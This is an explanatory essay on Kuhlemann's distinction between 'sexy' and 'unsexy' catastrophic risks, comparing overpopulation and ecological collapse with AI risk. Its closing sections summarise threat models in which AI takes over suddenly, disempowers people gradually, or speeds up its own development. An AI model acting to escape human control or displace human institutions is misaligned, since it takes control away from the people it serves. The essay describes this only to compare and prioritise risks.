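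In *World Population Prospects 2024*, still its flagship projection, the United Nations expects the world population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. The UN puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years before. The average woman now has 2.3 children, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

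Kuhlemann's claim that growth had "no end in sight" is therefore out of date, and she can't easily dismiss the new figures, since she called the UN's projections the gold standard. The revision also weakens her complaint about the "almost religious belief" that birth rates will fall without help, because they have fallen faster than the UN expected, and without the worldwide campaign for small families that she wanted.

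Her central claim still holds, because if seven billion people were already too many, then so are 10.2 billion. Nater (2024), writing for the advocacy group Population Connection in *New UN population projections*, similarly stresses that the peak is still above 10 billion and that numbers will hardly change between then and the end of the century. But Kuhlemann also says that the danger depends on how long the imbalance lasts, and an earlier peak should shorten it.

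### Could there be too few people?

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso reach almost the opposite conclusion in their book *After the Spike* (2025). They expect the world's population to peak within decades and then shrink with each generation as long as women have fewer than about two children on average. They argue that a smaller population would have fewer people to develop new ideas and share the cost of large projects, and that the decline would come too late to do much about climate change.

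Before the book came out, Kuhlemann had already replied to people who fear a shrinking population. She called the fear "primal and tribal", a leftover from times when survival depended on having enough young men to fight. In the interview she added that a smaller population could have cheaper homes, cleaner air and better-paid work. Her point about fighting doesn't address the worry about who will pay for pensions and care for the old. In *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reports a UN official's view that rapid growth makes it harder to end hunger and poverty, while rapid decline strains labour markets and social protection.

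Her ideal of one child would also shrink the population faster than she seems to realise. She said that if every couple had one child from now on, there would still be seven to eight billion people in 2100. But the UN's low variant reached 7.3 billion with an average family size well above one child, so the population under her scenario would have to be smaller, probably by billions. Each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and ten billion people would become little more than one billion in three generations.

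Her best reply would be that people could have more children again once the population reached a safe size. If soap operas can make small families normal, perhaps something else can do the same for larger ones. So far, though, governments that have tried to raise very low birth rates have had little lasting success. Demographers are now studying what happens after the population peaks. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a new study that follows 200 countries and territories to 2300.

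### Does the public neglect it?

The Global Challenges Foundation commissioned a survey in 2018 that is directly relevant to Kuhlemann's claim of neglect. Population Matters' *Global risks* says the survey covered more than 10,000 adults in nine countries, although it lists ten. Seventy per cent considered population growth a global catastrophic risk, down from 80% a year earlier. But only 23% thought it needed urgent action, compared with a third in 2017. Just over half expected further growth to have negative effects.

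So most people don't find this danger hard to imagine, which counts against Kuhlemann's idea that conceit keeps them from seeing it. The low figure for urgent action fits her account better, because people who think a danger is growing slowly may feel that it can wait, though we can't tell from the survey whether that was their reason. Respondents can also call something a catastrophic risk without having to do anything about it, and a fall of ten points in one year suggests that many people don't hold the view firmly.

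She has better evidence of neglect among people in power. According to Population Matters, a similar survey in 2014 found that the public tended to see population growth as a threat while policymakers overwhelmingly did not. This fits her complaint that politicians and experts avoid the subject, but policymakers would have given the same answers if they had considered the danger and judged it small.

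## Should AI rank above ecological risks, and how did the field respond?

Kuhlemann makes two claims about priorities that are easy to confuse. In her essay, she questions whether disasters that end humanity's future are dramatically more pressing than disasters that people survive. Her suggestion in a Cambridge talk that unsexy risks may be more urgent than sexy ones instead compares how disasters come about. A nuclear war from which people recover is sexy but not existential, while a slow loss of soil that left people unable to rebuild an industrial society would be both unsexy and existential.

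Urgency also differs from importance. A danger is urgent if people have to act soon to prevent it, and slow processes often need the earliest start because population growth and soil degradation take decades to reverse. Kuhlemann could be right that work on overpopulation can't wait, even if an AI takeover would be worse.

### Why Bostrom and Ord put extinction first

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that his conclusion about the value of small reductions in existential risk follows from many theories of value. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with goals its makers didn't intend would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, compared with 1 in 1,000 for climate change.

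These numbers were one person's judgements, made six years ago. Cooke reports that some researchers find them useful as order-of-magnitude estimates, while others think they are mostly guesses that look more rigorous than they are. Cooke also complains that some effective altruists accepted the numbers uncritically and based complicated life decisions on them.

Ord's figure for climate change covers only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover. It would exclude a famine that killed a billion people if the survivors later rebuilt.

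Ecological damage is much more likely to cause a disaster that people survive than to kill everyone. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong, Kuhlemann and colleagues agree with an earlier study that even a series of catastrophes would be unlikely to cause extinction unless one of them was decisive. The dispute is therefore largely about how bad a collapse would be if some people survived it.

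### How much does a collapse count?

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, calls this the "moral weight" of a catastrophe, or *w*:

*w* = expected value lost through the catastrophe ÷ expected value lost through human extinction

Extinction has a weight of 1. A collapse from which survivors soon recovered completely would have a long-term weight close to 0. If failing to recover is about as bad as extinction, the weight of a collapse, *w*, is roughly the probability that survivors fail to recover. Baum doesn't give a long-term figure for *w* and says that researchers have done little analysis of the question.

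Suppose, purely for illustration, that ecological damage has a 10% chance of causing a collapse this century. Give AI Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, with a weight of 1. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives these results:

| Weight of a collapse | Ecological risk | AI risk | AI risk ÷ ecological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
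| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 2 |

With a weight of 0.01, the ecological risk equals Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change. So someone can accept his estimate and still put the chance of collapse at 10%, as long as they think survivors would recover 99 times out of 100.

AI still ranks first when the weight is 0.5. To reverse the order, the chance of an ecological collapse would have to be above 20%, or the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. But the gap is only a factor of two, smaller than the *dramatic* one Kuhlemann questions, so other considerations, such as how much good the available work would do, could still affect the ranking.

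Suppose a programme to protect soil and water could cut the ecological risk by a twentieth, and the same money spent on AI safety could cut the AI risk by a fiftieth. If the ecological risk is given a weight of 0.5, the ecological programme removes 0.25 percentage points of weighted risk and the AI programme removes 0.2. If the weight is 0.01, the ecological programme removes 0.005 points, so the AI programme does forty times as much good.

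People who care mainly about the near future can give a catastrophe a high weight without taking a view about recovery. Baum notes that, over a short time horizon, a catastrophe that killed half of humanity might have a weight of about 0.5. This only partly supports Kuhlemann's argument, because she expects much of the harm from overpopulation to fall on later generations.

Giving more weight to collapse also makes many sexy risks more important. Baum writes about natural disasters, which researchers had tended to dismiss because humans have survived them for about 200,000 years. That record suggests the chance of natural extinction is only about 2 in a million each year. But it is weak evidence about collapse, since civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. A solar storm that hunter-gatherers would hardly have noticed could now damage power networks and satellites. Volcanic eruptions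 too small to threaten the species might still bring down a civilisation, and they happen more often than larger ones. Kuhlemann therefore needs a further reason to put gradual ecological damage ahead of solar storms, volcanoes and nuclear war.

### Would survivors rebuild?

Baum writes that Bostrom and Ord both briefly argue that survivors would very probably recover in most cases. Baum and colleagues are less optimistic in the trajectories paper. They ask whether survivors would still have agriculture and industry and, if not, whether they could redevelop them.

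They think agriculture would probably survive or return, because people would remember that farming can produce a lot of food, libraries would hold instructions, and crops bred over thousands of years would still be available for a while. But if people lost farming for a long time, they might have to wait for a suitable climate. Humans have had roughly their present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, but agriculture arose only in the current warm period, which began about 10,000 years ago and has been unusually stable.

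Industry would be harder to recover. It developed only once, in Britain, so nobody knows whether it was a likely result of farming or a historical accident. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced agricultural civilisations and large trading networks without industrialising. Earlier generations would also have burned the cheapest fossil fuels and mined the most accessible ores. But survivors could use water power and salvage steel from ruined cities, and they would know from the ruins that industry was possible.

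Baum and colleagues tentatively give recovery and permanent loss "comparable probabilities" if a catastrophe destroys industry, so a weight of around 0.5 is worth considering. They conclude that extinction risks "may not be categorically more important" than large risks short of extinction. Kuhlemann suggests something close to this in her abstract.

This gives her useful but limited support. The estimate is a rough judgement, and it applies to a collapse that ends industry everywhere, which is far worse than poor harvests or decades of expensive food. The paper also deals mainly with fast catastrophes, and notes that slow ones give people more time to adapt, although the new conditions may last longer. Fourteen people wrote it, so Kuhlemann may not agree with every judgement in it.

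How long recovery would take is just as uncertain. Jehn (2024) points out that it depends on how complex society was before the collapse, how much people lost and what level they want to regain. His three stages of recovery go from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to a pre-industrial society, then to an industrial one. He calls his timescales "very rough estimates".

The trajectories paper suggests a further argument for Kuhlemann that holds even if ecological damage wouldn't cause a collapse by itself. Survivors of a nuclear war might inherit salty, eroded farmland and find most of the accessible phosphorus, a crucial fertiliser, already used up. That slow damage would make recovery harder and raise the war's moral weight, an effect that a ranking that lists each risk separately would miss.

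### What researchers did with the essay

The guest editors, Häggström and Rhodes (2019), warned in *Guest editorial* that the rapid, dramatic scenarios in other papers could distract people from "gradual emergencies that are already ongoing", and called Kuhlemann's paper an "effective antidote". Editors rarely criticise the papers they publish, so this is weak evidence of wider support. Still, Häggström's warning applied partly to his own subject, since he wrote one of the issue's papers on AI.

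Baum made more limited use of the essay, citing it as one of three works comparing catastrophes that don't quickly cause extinction. The other two are the trajectories paper and a later study by Denkenberger and colleagues. He credits Kuhlemann there with contributing to the comparison of risks, but doesn't mention sexiness or overpopulation.

Cooke did more to introduce the typology to new readers. The forum summary, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere edited, presents the typology alongside ideas from disaster research and safety science that effective altruists tend to overlook. Cooke accepts the distinction cautiously, concluding that evaluations of catastrophic risk "may be biased" towards sexy risks, and suggests that "threats" might be a better word than "risks" for such a varied group.

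Cooke reports that the vast majority of researchers on global catastrophic risk don't take Kuhlemann's claim about overpopulation seriously. Cooke cites no survey to support this, and being unpopular doesn't make the claim wrong. But Cooke's report suggests that Kuhlemann's distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks has been taken up more widely than the example she most wanted to draw attention to.

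In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp challenge the field's priorities on different grounds, objecting that the standard definition of existential risk depends on an unusual set of values. They argue that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. They doubt that most people would see these outcomes as morally equivalent. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the question of what makes extinction bad.

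This criticism helps Kuhlemann less than it might seem. Someone who thinks a good future doesn't need advanced technology has less reason to treat the permanent loss of industry as almost as bad as extinction. If survivors could live well as farmers for a million years, a collapse would matter less in the long term. Cremer and Kemp's argument better supports concern for people alive now, whose suffering counts whether or not civilisation recovers.

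Futerman's *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* questions the habit of treating risks as largely independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which one is biggest. In Cooke's example, climate change, inequality and misinformation spread by AI drive a group of eco-terrorists to release engineered viruses, and badly run governments fail to stop the outbreak. If everyone dies, "extinction from synthetic biology" describes only part of what happened. The disaster is also hard to place in Kuhlemann's typology, because it has both sexy and unsexy causes.

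### Does fear of AI crowd out other fears?

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, make an argument very like Kuhlemann's, although they don't cite her. They take the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people seen as having exceptional or superhuman powers. Their main example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and their example of an uncharismatic one is climate change. They compare this contrast to one in conservation, where people care a lot about the Siberian tiger and much less about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

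A risk's charisma can change more easily than its sexiness. Agar and Vilaça think pandemics have become "anti-charismatic" because people want to forget the tedium and anger of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Kuhlemann's three contrasts wouldn't predict this change, since pandemics are still sudden and still clearly belong to medicine.

Agar and Vilaça also distinguish evidence from other influences on how much people worry. A scientific report showing that climate damage is speeding up is a good reason to worry more. A film with appealing actors may also make people worry more, but it isn't evidence. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities gave people some reason to worry more about superintelligence, but suspect that films caused part of the increase. They don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people now worry about it too much.

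Their concern about climate change relies on the "finite pool of worry", an idea they take from the psychologist Elke Weber. If people can only worry so much, more fear of rogue AI should leave less worry for the climate.

Research gives this idea little support. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too. This evidence is observational, so a general rise in anxiety could explain why the two worries increased together.

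Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a similar claim about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing them headlines about different effects of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but didn't make them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

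The experiments had people read a few headlines, which is very different from growing up with the *Terminator* films, and compared AI risks with each other, not with soil erosion. They also measured what people said they worried about, while Kuhlemann's complaint is about resources and air time, which are limited even if worry isn't. A funder can't spend the same dollar on both AI safety and soil, and a researcher who switches to pandemics has less time for ecosystems.

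### AI dangers that build up slowly

Häggström and Rhodes report that Jebari and Lundborg argued in the same special issue that a very rapid machine takeover was less likely than others had suggested. Researchers have since described in more detail how AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually.

In *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. Accumulative risks arise when AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, weaker security, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms wear down institutions and reinforce one another until society can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived.

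Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. People could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system staged a coup.

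Both dangers look unsexy on most of Kuhlemann's tests. They are gradual, and understanding them takes economics and political science as well as computer science. They also depend on behaviour. Each company that replaces its staff may be making a sensible decision on its own, but many small acts together could create a danger that no single company intended, which Kuhlemann calls a "pattern of risking". Only the central role of technology makes these risks look sexy. Sexy and unsexy risks therefore don't divide neatly into AI and ecology, and Kuhlemann's reasoning may support more work on AI's gradual dangers as well as on ecological ones.

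Sudden dangers from AI have also become less speculative since she wrote. In 2018, an AI that could do much of an AI researcher's job was still hypothetical. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Many accounts of a rapid takeover start with AI speeding up its own development in this way. This makes it harder to attribute concern about a takeover mainly to films or conceit, though it doesn't show that one will happen.

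It also weakens Kuhlemann's claim about urgency. At the rate she cites, soil erosion would reduce crop yields by about 3% over ten years if nothing offset it. Someone who thinks an AI takeover could happen within that time has a good reason to work on AI first. They could still want governments to start protecting soil now, because the losses add up and take a long time to reverse.
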